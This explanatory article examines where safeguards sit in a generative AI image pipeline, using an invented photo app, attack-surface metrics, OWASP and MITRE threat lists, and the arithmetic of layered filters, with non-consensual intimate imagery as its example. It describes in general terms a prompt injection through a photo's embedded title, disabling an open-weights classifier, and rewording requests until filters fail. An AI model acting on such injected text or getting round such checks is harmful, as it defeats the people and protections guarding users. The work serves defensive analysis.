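# Where safeguards sit in a generative AI deployment pipeline, and what they miss

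## The stages of a deployment pipeline and who controls them

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in answer to a request. Most people use one through an app or a website, which passes the request to a model running on a company's servers. A different company may have trained that model, on pictures and text that somebody else collected from the internet. The deployment pipeline is the whole chain from the training data to the content a person sees, including the services that host models and the platforms where people share the results.

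A safeguard is any measure meant to stop, limit or trace harmful use of a model. Companies can put one at almost every stage. They can leave material out of the training data, refuse a request, block a finished picture or close an account. How much protection this gives depends on which stages can enforce a rule that users cannot switch off, and on what passes through the pipeline without being checked at any stage.

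Researchers have measured the problem best for image generators and for one kind of harm, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. NCII is hard for automated checks to identify. Its defining feature is the lack of consent, which the image itself does not usually reveal, according to a 2024 report on synthetic content by NIST, the US standards agency. Much of the published guidance concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where consent is not at issue, though many of the same safeguards apply to both.

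### The parties and the stages

Larkspur is an invented model that edits photographs. A user uploads a picture, types an instruction such as "make it look like winter", and gets an altered picture back. The developer is the company that trains Larkspur. The host stores the model or runs it for others, here on rented servers. The deployer builds a product on it, here a phone app for touching up holiday photos. The user is whoever opens the app.

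One company may fill several of these roles. For example, *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes safeguards at Runway, which makes generative video tools, that run from model development through product launches to what users generate. In other cases, the roles belong to separate firms that have little to do with each other. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, treats this as a case of the "many hands" problem, in which it becomes hard to determine who is responsible for a system because many people at many organisations contribute to it.

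The pipeline can be divided into stages in several valid ways. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* counts eight stages, starting with the creation of the original works, long before model training. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, starts with planning and ends with operation. Separating the steps around a single request helps in placing safeguards, because a different party may control each step. Divided this way, Larkspur has ten stages.

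| Stage | Who controls it | What kind of safeguard fits there |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Developer | Filters on the training data |
| Training | Developer | Training against harmful outputs; stress tests |
| Release | Developer | Limits on who gets the model; a licence |
| Hosting | Host | Assessment and removal of models and add-ons |
| Product | Deployer | Choice of features; terms of use; age or identity checks |
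| Prompt check | Host or deployer | Word lists and classifiers |
| Generation | Host runs it, on the developer's model | Safeguards inside the model; watermarks |
| Output check | Host or deployer | Classifiers on the finished picture |
| Account monitoring | Host or deployer | Rate limits, warnings, suspensions |
| Sharing and removal | User, then the platform that shows the picture | Reports, labels, matching against known images |

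The order is a simplification. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), another work on copyright, objects to the word "chain" because the stages branch and feed back into each other. For instance, Larkspur's developer might train the next version on pictures that users made with this one, and a user might retrain a copy and upload it to a new host.

### Data, training and release

Larkspur's developer first collects pictures with captions. It can leave out websites known for abusive material and then run a classifier over the rest. A classifier is a program, usually itself a trained model, that sorts items into categories, often by giving each one a score. The developer chooses the score at which to discard a picture. A cut-off that is too strict, as NIST notes, removes harmless pictures that the model needed for ordinary work, while one that is too loose lets harmful pictures through. Google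 describes filtering of this kind at several points in preparing the data for Gemma, a family of models it offers for download.

Even with a perfect filter, a model can combine things it learned from separate images, which NIST calls compositional generation. If Larkspur has learned what naked bodies look like from some images and what a particular person looks like from others, it may be able to generate a naked image of that person, even if the training data never contained one. The developer therefore has to consider which harmless categories to include together, as well as which images are harmful on their own.

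Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model. At this stage the developer can train the model further so that it refuses certain requests or produces certain content badly, and can test it by trying to provoke harmful outputs, which is known as red teaming. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of guidelines from the child-safety organisation Thorn, recommends red teaming throughout development, rather than once just before launch, and feeding the findings back into training.

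At release, the developer decides who gets the weights. It can keep them on its own servers, give them to selected hosts under contract, or release them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. This choice largely determines which later stages can enforce restrictions. The developer can also write a licence that forbids certain uses, or open the model to a small group first and watch for abuse. Larkspur's developer gives the weights to one host under contract.

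### Hosting and the product

Thorn distinguishes first-party hosts, which offer only models built by their own organisation, from third-party hosts, which offer models from outside developers, sometimes in very large numbers. It asks both to assess a model before making it available. If a first-party host finds that a model can produce abuse material, and retraining is impractical, Thorn advises restricting it to "hosted-generation only", which means people may send requests to the model but may not download it. The host can then keep filtering prompts, and nobody can run the weights in private. A third-party host that cannot test every upload can instead require developers to fill in a child-safety section on the model card, a short document describing the model, and use that to decide whether to offer it. This check is much weaker because the host is relying on the word of the developer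 it is supposed to be checking.

Hosts often store adapters as well as complete models. An adapter is a small add-on file, made by further training, that changes what a model produces. The most common type is called a LoRA. One user might make an adapter that gives every picture the look of an old postcard, and another might make one that reproduces a particular person's face. Larkspur's developer has no part in either, so only the host that stores the file can refuse it.

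Next, the deployer, here the maker of the photo app, decides whether users can type anything they like or only choose from a menu of effects, whether the app accepts pictures of people at all, and whether it has a public gallery. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) counts such choices as separate points of intervention, listing interface design, access controls and terms of use alongside filters on prompts and outputs. A menu of twelve seasonal effects leaves very little room for abuse but makes the app less useful.

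The deployer cannot change the model. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, draws a boundary where the deployer's product meets the provider's model. Beyond that boundary, the deployer can rely only on its choice of model, the terms of its contract and any duties that regulation places on the provider. If Larkspur proves good at removing clothes from photographs, the app's makers can add checks around it or switch to another model, but they cannot retrain it. The developer, meanwhile, does not know what each app is for. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues on similar grounds that policymakers should not treat developers' duties as a complete substitute for authority further down the pipeline. It focuses on businesses that let AI systems take actions, and it separates the question of who may release a dangerous capability from who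 may authorise a particular use of it.

### A single request

A user then opens the app, uploads a photograph and types an instruction. The prompt is everything the user gives the model, which for an image editor includes the picture as well as the words. The host or the deployer can check the prompt before it reaches the model. The simplest check is a blocklist, which stops any prompt containing certain words. It takes little computation but is rigid, and it makes mistakes with words that have both a harmful and an innocent meaning. A classifier can weigh several features of the prompt together. Both have trouble with NCII because, as NIST explains, a request to edit a picture of a person looks much the same whether or not that person agreed to it.

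If the request passes, the model generates the picture. Nobody intervenes during generation, so only the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights can still prevent a harmful result. The host or the developer can also add a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture that lets someone with the right tool identify its source. A watermark doesn't block a harmful picture, but it can help to trace one later.

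In the output check, a classifier examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful result from an innocent-looking prompt. NIST found little public information about how developers train these classifiers or what they block.

Unlike the other checks, account monitoring covers many requests over time. Someone who has twenty prompts refused in an hour and keeps rewording them shows a pattern that no single prompt would reveal. The host or the deployer can slow the account down, warn its owner or close it. Thorn adds that enforcement can apply to the model as well as the person, so when a prompt gets through and produces abuse material, the operator can add a filter rule that blocks that prompt and its variants for everyone.

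Pipelines for text models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) have more stages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) includes document retrieval, stored memory and the use of outside tools. It places the enforcement point for an agent at the tool call, when the agent sends a request to another program. Image editors have no close equivalent, so evidence about them does not settle how well a check at the tool call works.

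### Sharing and removal

The user saves the picture and posts it on a social network, where a stranger sees it. The network may have no connection to Larkspur's developer, host or deployer. It did not see the prompt and does not know the results of the earlier checks.

A file, model or tool may come with metadata, which is data that describes it, such as tags, ratings or a record of its origin. A photograph's metadata can include the time, the place, the device and a note that an AI system edited the image. NIST treats such records as useful evidence but warns that people can falsify them.

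The network can also use hashes, short codes computed from a file, to compare the picture with images already identified as abusive. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, so even the smallest change to the picture defeats it. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when someone compresses or brightens the picture, but it occasionally produces false matches. Platforms can share a database of hashes without sharing the images. The method limits the spread of a picture but cannot prevent the first posting, because someone has to find and confirm the image before its hash can go into the database. For NCII, this is often the person in the picture, who may be the only one able to say that there was no consent and who had no part in any earlier stage.

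### Written rules and enforcement points

Nearly every party in the pipeline publishes rules. Larkspur's developer has a licence, the host has a content policy and the app has terms of use, and all three forbid NCII. An enforcement point, by contrast, is a stage where some party can refuse, remove or block, and where the user cannot switch that check off.

Thorn's guidelines rate telling customers that abuse is prohibited as an "incremental" step, but rate detecting abusive inputs and outputs, and having a mechanism to act on violations, as "significant". They address both significant measures to organisations that keep their models closed, because only an organisation that runs the model receives the prompts and the pictures.

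A safeguard that is an enforcement point on a host's servers can become optional when users run the model on their own computers. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.0 as open weights in August 2022, with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usage terms were effectively unenforceable once people had the weights, and that anyone who downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier.

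Moderators still use written rules to decide what to remove, and companies use them as grounds for closing accounts. Some rules are addressed to companies rather than users. In December 2025, Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint safety protocol covering everything from training to content moderation (Thorn, 2025). The protocol is guidance, so it takes effect only where a developer or host builds the checks it recommends. AISI accepts in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that testing models before deployment cannot fully prevent misuse, and calls for measures in how people train, distribute and use them.

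An enforcement point can only catch harmful material that reaches it. Larkspur's prompt check may be impossible to switch off and still receive only the typed instruction. If the app also lets users name their albums, tag their pictures and load adapters from elsewhere, harmful material can be in an album title, a tag or an adapter that is never checked.

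## Listing every place that needs a check

A team can find gaps like these by listing every place where material can enter or leave the product and marking the places that a check covers. Software engineers call this attack-surface analysis. A system's attack surface is all the points where outsiders can put something in or get something out. Early work on the method dealt with operating systems, where an attacker usually wants control of the machine. Someone who misuses an image generator usually wants only the picture, so not all of the method carries over to generative AI.

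### Counting the openings in Windows

In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) advised Microsoft's customers to install only the features they needed. An attacker cannot exploit code that isn't running, even if it contains an undiscovered flaw. Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, also identified 17 Windows features likely to give an attacker a way in, such as an enabled guest account or a file that anyone can change.

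The same year, Howard, Pincus and Wing extended the list to 20 features in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* and used it to compare versions of Windows. They preferred this to counting bugs, because a bug count misses undiscovered bugs and treats trivial and serious ones alike. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights. An open socket (a network connection point where a program is listening) counts 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's powers. The riskiest kind of service counts 2.1, about five times as much as the safest.

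Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's security checklist, which meant turning off services, deleting accounts and tightening permissions, lowered the score to 395.4. Doing the same on Windows 2000 lowered its score from 342.2 to 305.1. On Windows Server 2003, turning on the web server raised the score only slightly.

These figures matched what had happened in practice. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread through the web server and did not affect machines set up according to the checklist. Windows 2000 came with the web server already on, and many people whose machines caught the worm, including one of the paper's authors, did not know they were running it.

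Howard and colleagues warned against relying on the total score. Suppose one system has ten open sockets and no guest accounts, and another has ten guest accounts and no open sockets. With equal weights they get the same score, although they are open to different attacks. The paper recommends comparing versions of the same system, one kind of opening at a time, and calls it a big mistake to rank Windows against Linux by their scores. Microsoft's marketing was less careful at the launch of Windows Server 2003, when its chief executive announced "60 percent less attack surface area" than an older version. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, asked what the target was supposed to be and what attacks the number referred to.

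### A ratio of damage to effort

The list of 20 features worked only for Windows. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, gave a definition that applies to any program. It uses four terms:

- An entry point is a method (a named piece of code that does one job) through which data comes in from outside.
- An exit point is a method through which data goes out.
- A channel is a means of connecting to the system, such as a socket.
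- An untrusted data item is something stored, such as a file or a browser cookie, that both outsiders and the system can read or write. Through it, an attacker can leave harmful data today that takes effect next week.

Some openings are more useful to an attacker than others, so Manadhata and Wing give each one a damage-to-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do through it divided by the work needed to access it. For a method, they estimate damage from the privileges it runs with and effort from the access rights a caller needs. A method that has full control of the machine and requires no login gets a high ratio. They estimate damage from the protocol for channels and from the type of data for data items.

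The attack surface is then three sums, where *r* is the damage-to-effort ratio:

(Σ *r*(method), Σ *r*(channel), Σ *r*(data item))

The first sum runs over all entry and exit points, the second over all channels, and the third over all untrusted data items. Keeping the three sums separate avoids some of the problems with the single Windows score.

Manadhata and Wing tried the measure on two widely used file transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Wu-FTPD had the larger total for methods, ProFTPD had a slightly larger total for data items, and the two tied on channels. An operator choosing between them would therefore have to decide which kind of exposure mattered more. The totals also don't measure how many flaws a program contains, so a program with a small attack surface can still have a serious bug in the part it exposes.

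### Every access must pass a check

An inventory only shows where the openings are, while the older principle of complete mediation requires guarding them. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it depends on a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

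Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the result may no longer be right. For example, a host might scan an adapter when its maker uploads it and record that it passed. If the maker later replaces the file and the host doesn't repeat the scan, the record applies only to the old file. The same can happen with a name that the app checks when someone opens an account but not when they change it.

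Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. This makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. If a list of permitted things is missing an entry, someone gets refused and complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed. Blocklists have this weakness, and so do classifiers that let everything pass unless it scores as harmful. A menu of approved photo effects is a list of permitted things, which is part of why it is safer than a text box.

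Saltzer and Schroeder's checks were simpler than the ones a generative product needs. Their system looked up whether a person had permission to open a file, and the answer was a definite yes or no. A classifier that examines a picture makes an estimate. Complete mediation can guarantee that the picture reaches the classifier, but not that the classifier labels it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder also presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. On that reading, an unchecked point is a reason to look closely, but the designer may still decide to leave it unchecked.

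### Fourteen points on a photo app

Suppose the photo app built on Larkspur now lets users load adapters, group their pictures into projects and publish them in a public gallery. A second model writes a caption for each picture, using the picture and the data embedded in the original photo, such as the place and any title the camera's owner typed in. The app has two checks, a prompt filter and an image classifier that examines the uploaded photo and the final image.

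The inventory has eight entry points and six exit points. Each is a part of the product that a user would recognise, so the count is looser than Manadhata and Wing's, which goes through the code method by method.

| Point | Direction | A model reads or makes it | Other people can see or use it | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | In | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uploaded photo | In | Yes | No | Yes |
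| File name | In | No | Yes, on download | No |
| Embedded photo data | In | Yes | Yes, on download | No |
| Adapter file | In | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapter description | In | No | Yes | No |
| Display name | In | No | Yes | No |
| Project title | In | No | Yes | No |
| Final image | Out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thumbnail | Out | No | Yes | No |
| Gallery page | Out | No | Yes | No |
| Share link | Out | No | Yes | No |
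| Caption | Out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notification | Out | No | Yes | No |

The app's coverage, the share of its entry and exit points that a check examines, is 3 of 14, or about 21%. Coverage measured by traffic would probably be much higher, because most people only upload a photo, type a request and save the picture. But content can reach other people through all eleven unchecked points, whereas the prompt and the uploaded photo stay between the user and the app.

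Several of the points depend on each other. The thumbnail is a smaller, cropped copy of the final image, so the classifier has in effect already checked it. The project title, which nothing checks, appears again on the gallery page, in share-link previews on other websites, and in notifications to the user's followers. A single check when the user types the title would cover all three. Howard and colleagues describe a similar case in Windows. A flaw in the component that displayed web pages could be attacked through both the browser and an email program, because both passed pages to it, so guarding the browser alone would have left the email route open.

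Checks at separate points can also miss harm that comes from a combination. For example, an image classifier allows an ordinary portrait, but the portrait becomes harassment when a gallery page shows it under a title that names the person and makes a degrading sexual claim. A text filter might catch the claim, but if it checks only the title, it cannot detect that the picture shows a real person.

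### Why the count is not the risk

The table counts a file name that almost nobody sees the same as an adapter that thousands of people could use, so it doesn't show that the app is 79% unprotected. The damage-to-effort ratio is meant to correct for this, and some invented scores show how much difference it makes.

Suppose each of the three checked points has a ratio of 4 and each of the other eleven has a ratio of 0.5. If we add the ratios into one total for simplicity, the checked points account for 12 out of 17.5, or 69% of the attack surface. Now suppose the app starts letting users share adapters with everyone. Once one person trains an adapter that reproduces somebody's face, everyone else can use it with a single tap. If that raises the ratio for adapter files from 0.5 to 10, the checked share drops to 12 out of 27, or 44%. An app maker who tracked only the count would still see 3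 out of 14, because the number of points and the checks have not changed.

The scores are hard to choose. Manadhata and Wing could estimate damage from privileges because, on a server, privileges largely determine what an intruder can do. A picture has no comparable setting. Users with the same privileges can produce a harmless picture or NCII, and the only difference between the two may be consent. The damage depends on what the picture means and whom it shows, and neither can be found in the program's code.

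Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability in a way that makes the problem clearer. They take everything a system can actually do and subtract everything it was meant to do:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Here Beh is the set of all possible behaviours, and whatever is left over is a vulnerability. In the web page flaw, the program was meant to display an object embedded in the page if the user's settings allowed it. Because the program did not check its input properly, an object longer than 512 bytes could run an attacker's code. The intended behaviour fits on one line, so it is easy to see where the actual behaviour differs. Nobody can write a comparable line for "no sexual images of real people without their consent". Larkspur's developer has only a general idea of the intended behaviour, so it cannot carry out the subtraction.

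The damage-to-effort ratio also does not measure how many different inputs an entry point accepts. The app's earlier menu of twelve seasonal effects counts as one entry point in the inventory, and so does a box where users can type anything. If both run with the same privileges and are open to the same users, they get the same ratio. Yet a tester could try all twelve menu options in an afternoon, while a box that holds a hundred lower-case letters and spaces accepts 27¹⁰⁰ different strings, a number with 144 digits. The ratio therefore stays the same if the app's makers replace the menu with the box, even though that may be their most important safety decision.

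For a generative product, the inventory is more useful than the score. It can show that nobody has assigned a check to the project title, or that a new version of the app has three more openings than the last. Deciding how much each opening matters requires judging who might use it and what they might do.

### What the AI threat lists add

Several organisations publish lists of the ways AI systems go wrong. These lists fill some of the gaps in a plain count of openings because they describe attacks that work through meaning.

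The best-known list is the Top 10 for applications built on large language models, which produce text. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is in first place, as in the previous edition. This is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend, and it may come from an attacker who hides instructions in something the model reads. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. In the photo app, the captioning model may follow an instruction that someone has put in the title field of a photo's embedded data.

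Two other entries, supply chain risk and improper output handling, also apply to the unchecked points. Supply chain risk concerns parts that come from outside. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the previous edition, named LoRA adapters as a source of new risk. Improper output handling concerns what happens when another program receives the model's output. It now includes programs that automatically fetch any outside file mentioned in the output, which an attacker can use to smuggle data out. A gallery page that displayed captions carelessly could have this flaw.

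The 2026 edition is also the first to test expert opinion against records of real incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 of them from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks rarely succeeded or if companies kept them quiet. Vulnerability databases are a poor place to look for NCII, because someone who uses an image editor to abuse another person has not necessarily exploited a flaw in the software.

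MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and the technique used. It is growing quickly, from 66 techniques in the September 2025 version (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the November version (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for its use, and labels those that have worked only in a research setting "feasible". In May 2026 MITRE added more techniques and a filter for these grades (Cunningham, 2026), which app makers can use to deal first with the techniques that attackers are known to use.

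NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, is organised by type of harm instead. One of its twelve risks is obscene, degrading and abusive content, so it covers NCII directly, which none of OWASP's ten headings does. It is less useful for finding which part of a product the harm might pass through. OWASP's new edition has an appendix linking its ten risks to AI 600-1, ATLAS and seven other frameworks, so a company can look up the same problem in each.

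The OWASP and MITRE lists are mainly about models. In the photo app, a model reads or makes six of the fourteen points: the prompt, the uploaded photo, the embedded data, the adapter file, the final image and the caption. Each of these fits under at least one OWASP heading. The other eight are auxiliary surfaces, parts of the product other than the main prompt and output. They include the file name, the adapter description, the display name and the project title, which one user writes and others read. No OWASP heading covers abusive words in any of them. The OWASP guide *Input threats*, which lists the attacks people can carry out by using an AI system, also focuses on attempts to manipulate the model, extract data from it or exhaust its resources.

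One reason is that these lists are written for security teams, who protect a company's systems and data from attackers. With NCII, the person harmed may have no connection to the company, and the user may be operating every feature as designed. A company could address all ten OWASP entries and still have no check on its project titles.

A change to the product can also turn an auxiliary surface into model input. If the app's makers let the captioning model use the project title, the title becomes a possible route for prompt injection as well as a place for abuse. This happens more often with agents, which read file names, tool descriptions and messages from other programs. Invicti points out that each new connection to an outside tool gives the model another source of text with no boundary between trusted and untrusted material. An agent's inventory therefore goes out of date faster than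 an image editor's, and its owner has to repeat it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

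## How layers of moderation add up

Even if the makers of the photo app close some of these gaps and have several checks, run by different parties at different stages, each check will still miss something. How much harmful material gets through depends on whether the checks miss the same things and on how much traffic avoids all of them. Social media companies were combining imperfect measures long before image generators existed, so their experience is a useful starting point.

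### Four techniques, before or after the fact

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, sorts what moderators do into four techniques:

- Excluding keeps people out of a community.
- Pricing makes taking part cost something, in money or in effort.
- Organizing changes what reaches readers, for example by deleting, labelling or filtering posts.
- Norm-setting teaches people what the community expects of them.

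The photo app could use all four. Closing an account is exclusion, and an identity check is a form of pricing because it takes users time. An image classifier is a form of organizing, and a warning above the text box is an attempt at norm-setting. For Grimmelmann, the aim is to keep abuse within acceptable limits while keeping the cost of moderation manageable. He doesn't expect these measures to eliminate abuse.

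Moderators can apply each technique automatically or by hand, openly or in secret, and centrally or through many people. They can also act *ex ante* (beforehand) or *ex post* (afterwards), though which label fits depends on the event one counts from. Grimmelmann classes spam filters as ex post, presumably because the sender has written the message by then. *Content Moderation Online*, a law review article, treats content moderation as ex ante because it stops speech from reaching an audience. Larkspur's output check runs after the model has made the picture but before the user sees it, so it could be either.

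For a generator, it is clearer to say whether moderation happens before generation, before delivery or after publication. After publication, moderators may have complaints and some idea of how people are using the picture, which they lack at the earlier stages, but by then strangers may have seen it.

Grimmelmann also compares software with human moderators. Software costs a lot to set up but very little per decision, and it can fail all at once. A tired moderator lets one bad picture through, while a classifier that cannot recognise a certain kind of picture may let through every picture of that kind until someone notices.

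### Moderating models as well as posts

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, apply the same questions to Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, sites where users upload AI models for others to download or run. They argue that a model is harder to moderate than a post because it is both content and a tool. It may be able to reproduce material from its training data, so the host could be storing something unlawful. People can also use it to make new material for purposes its uploader never considered.

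In one of their cases, from 2022, a researcher retrained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for far-right hate speech. He let it post over 30,000 messages on the same board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later, the company's chief executive offered to leave the model online if the researcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run it with a click. In Grimmelmann's terms, this combined labelling with pricing, since running a model on one's own computer takes time and skill. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which is true but doesn't settle whether a company should distribute it.

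Gorwa and Veale identify four practices the industry has developed, which they consider important but limited: licences, access restrictions, automated moderation and making policy in the open. Only access restrictions and automated moderation can be enforcement points, and only while the host controls the file.

### A simulation of combined measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated the spread of false claims on Twitter to estimate how much several measures achieve together. They identified 430 false or misleading stories in 1.04 billion posts about the 2020 US election. They then looked for bursts of rapid sharing within these stories and kept the 454 bursts that their model could reproduce, which contained about 10.5 million posts.

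The model comes from research on infectious disease, where a few "super-spreaders" infect many others. It moves forward in steps of five minutes:

E[*y*ₜ] = exp(α + β*v*ₜ₋₁)

*v*ₜ = *v*ₜ₋₁δe^(−λt) + *x*ₜ₋₁

Here *y* is the number of posts in a step, and E[*y*] is its expected value. Virality, *v*, is how visible the story is. The term *x* is the logarithm of the total number of followers of the accounts that have just posted. The parameter α sets the background rate of posting, β sets how strongly virality affects it, and δ and λ make virality fade. A post from an account with many followers therefore makes further posts more likely, and those posts in turn raise the chance of more.

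Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted the model to each burst. They then changed one thing at a time, such as removing certain accounts or stopping all posts after a delay, and ran the simulation 500 times.

| Measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cut every story's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
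| Prompt users to think, so that they share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% |

The first three rows assume that the platform identifies and acts on every false story, which no platform could do. The modest combination is more realistic. It slows 5% of the stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four hours. It also includes the 10% reduction in sharing, keeps already banned accounts off the platform, and applies the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. Together these measures do about as much as removing every story after four hours. The aggressive version acts on twice as many stories in half the time, with stronger measures, and gains only another ten percentage points.

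Nobody has tested these combinations on a real platform. Twitter may already have been using some of the measures when the data were collected. If so, the figures show the effect of doing more of them. Few experiments separate the effects of the measures they combine. *Online Interventions Addressing Health Misinformation*, a review of 22 studies, found two that combined teaching people about misinformation with correcting false posts, but could not clearly distinguish the effects of the teaching from those of the corrections.

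### The arithmetic of layers

A filter on an image generator either blocks a request or lets it through, so the calculation is simpler, but companies rarely do it. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps.

Suppose there are *k* filters, and the first misses a share *m*₁ of harmful requests, the second *m*₂, and so on. Suppose also that they fail independently, which means that knowing one filter missed a request tells you nothing about whether the next will. The share that gets past all of them is the product:

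M = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ

With three filters that each miss 10%, M is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 100 succeed.

Now suppose the filters have a shared blind spot, a set of harmful cases that all of them miss for the same reason. If it makes up a share *c* of harmful requests, then:

M = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ)

Each *m* is now the miss rate outside the blind spot. If *c* is 2%, M is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the earlier figure, although each filter still catches 90% of everything outside the blind spot.

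Some requests may never meet the filters at all, for example because a company offers the same model through two products and filters only one. If a share *q* of harmful requests does meet them, the full formula is:

M = (1 − *q*) + *q* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ)]

If 5% of harmful requests take an unchecked route, M is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.021, or about 7%. About 7,000 in 100,000 harmful requests would then succeed, compared with the 100 that the filters alone seemed to let through.

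The formula also makes it possible to compare improvements:

| Change | Successes per 100,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 6,993 |
| Add a fourth filter that misses 10% | 6,909 |
| Halve the blind spot, from 2% to 1% | 6,044 |
| Halve the unchecked route, from 5% to 2.5% | 4,546 |

The fourth filter stops only 84 more requests. Adding a hundred more filters like it would still let 6,900 requests through, because none of them would catch requests that fall in the blind spot or take the unchecked route.

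The share of harmful traffic that a company checks, *q*, is hard to estimate. It may be much lower than the share of all traffic checked, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to look for the unchecked route. A company might filter 99% of all requests but only half of the harmful ones, and it has the least information about the route it doesn't check. In the Twitter simulations, too, the main limit on removing or slowing stories was the share of them the platform acted on.

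### False alarms add up too

A harmless request has to get past every filter, so each new layer is another chance to block it by mistake. If three filters each block 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

Suppose the app receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and runs them all through the three filters. The filters would block about 29,700 harmless requests and, with the 7% miss rate above, 930 harmful ones. That is about 32 harmless requests blocked for every harmful one.

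If the filters all made the same mistakes, together they would block only 1% of harmless requests. Shared mistakes therefore keep false alarms down but let more abuse through. A company that adds a very different kind of filter to catch more abuse should expect to block more harmless requests from ordinary users as well.

Real layers can also affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small text model and sent it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one of them caused a refusal on 60 prompts. When they ran all seven together, the system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the model's input instead of just allowing or blocking it, so combining them with others produced new refusals.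 Ordinary requests would cause far fewer false alarms than these deliberately awkward prompts, but a company still cannot work out how many harmless requests a stack will refuse from separate tests of its parts.

### Whether layers fail independently

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason developed to explain accidents. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. The idea is now used well beyond accident research. *Good Enough Interventions* (2020), a blog post about election misinformation, recommends stacking small measures in this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that OpenAI's core safety principles include defence in depth, an older name for the same idea.

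Perneger (2005) explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the holes in Reason's model open and close at random, with the emphasis on chance rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where nobody is trying to give a patient the wrong drug, but someone misusing an image generator can keep rewording a request until it works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. If the chance per attempt is 2.1%, as it is with the blind spot, this rises to 88%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. The chance of success would be higher for a person who learns from refusals and lower for one whose account is closed after the tenth refusal.

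Perneger also asked 85 health-care professionals familiar with the Swiss cheese model how to make a system safer. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both are correct under the model. In the example above, plugging a hole would have been the better choice.

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran one million more and compared the answers with those of another program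 that had already been through several million tests.

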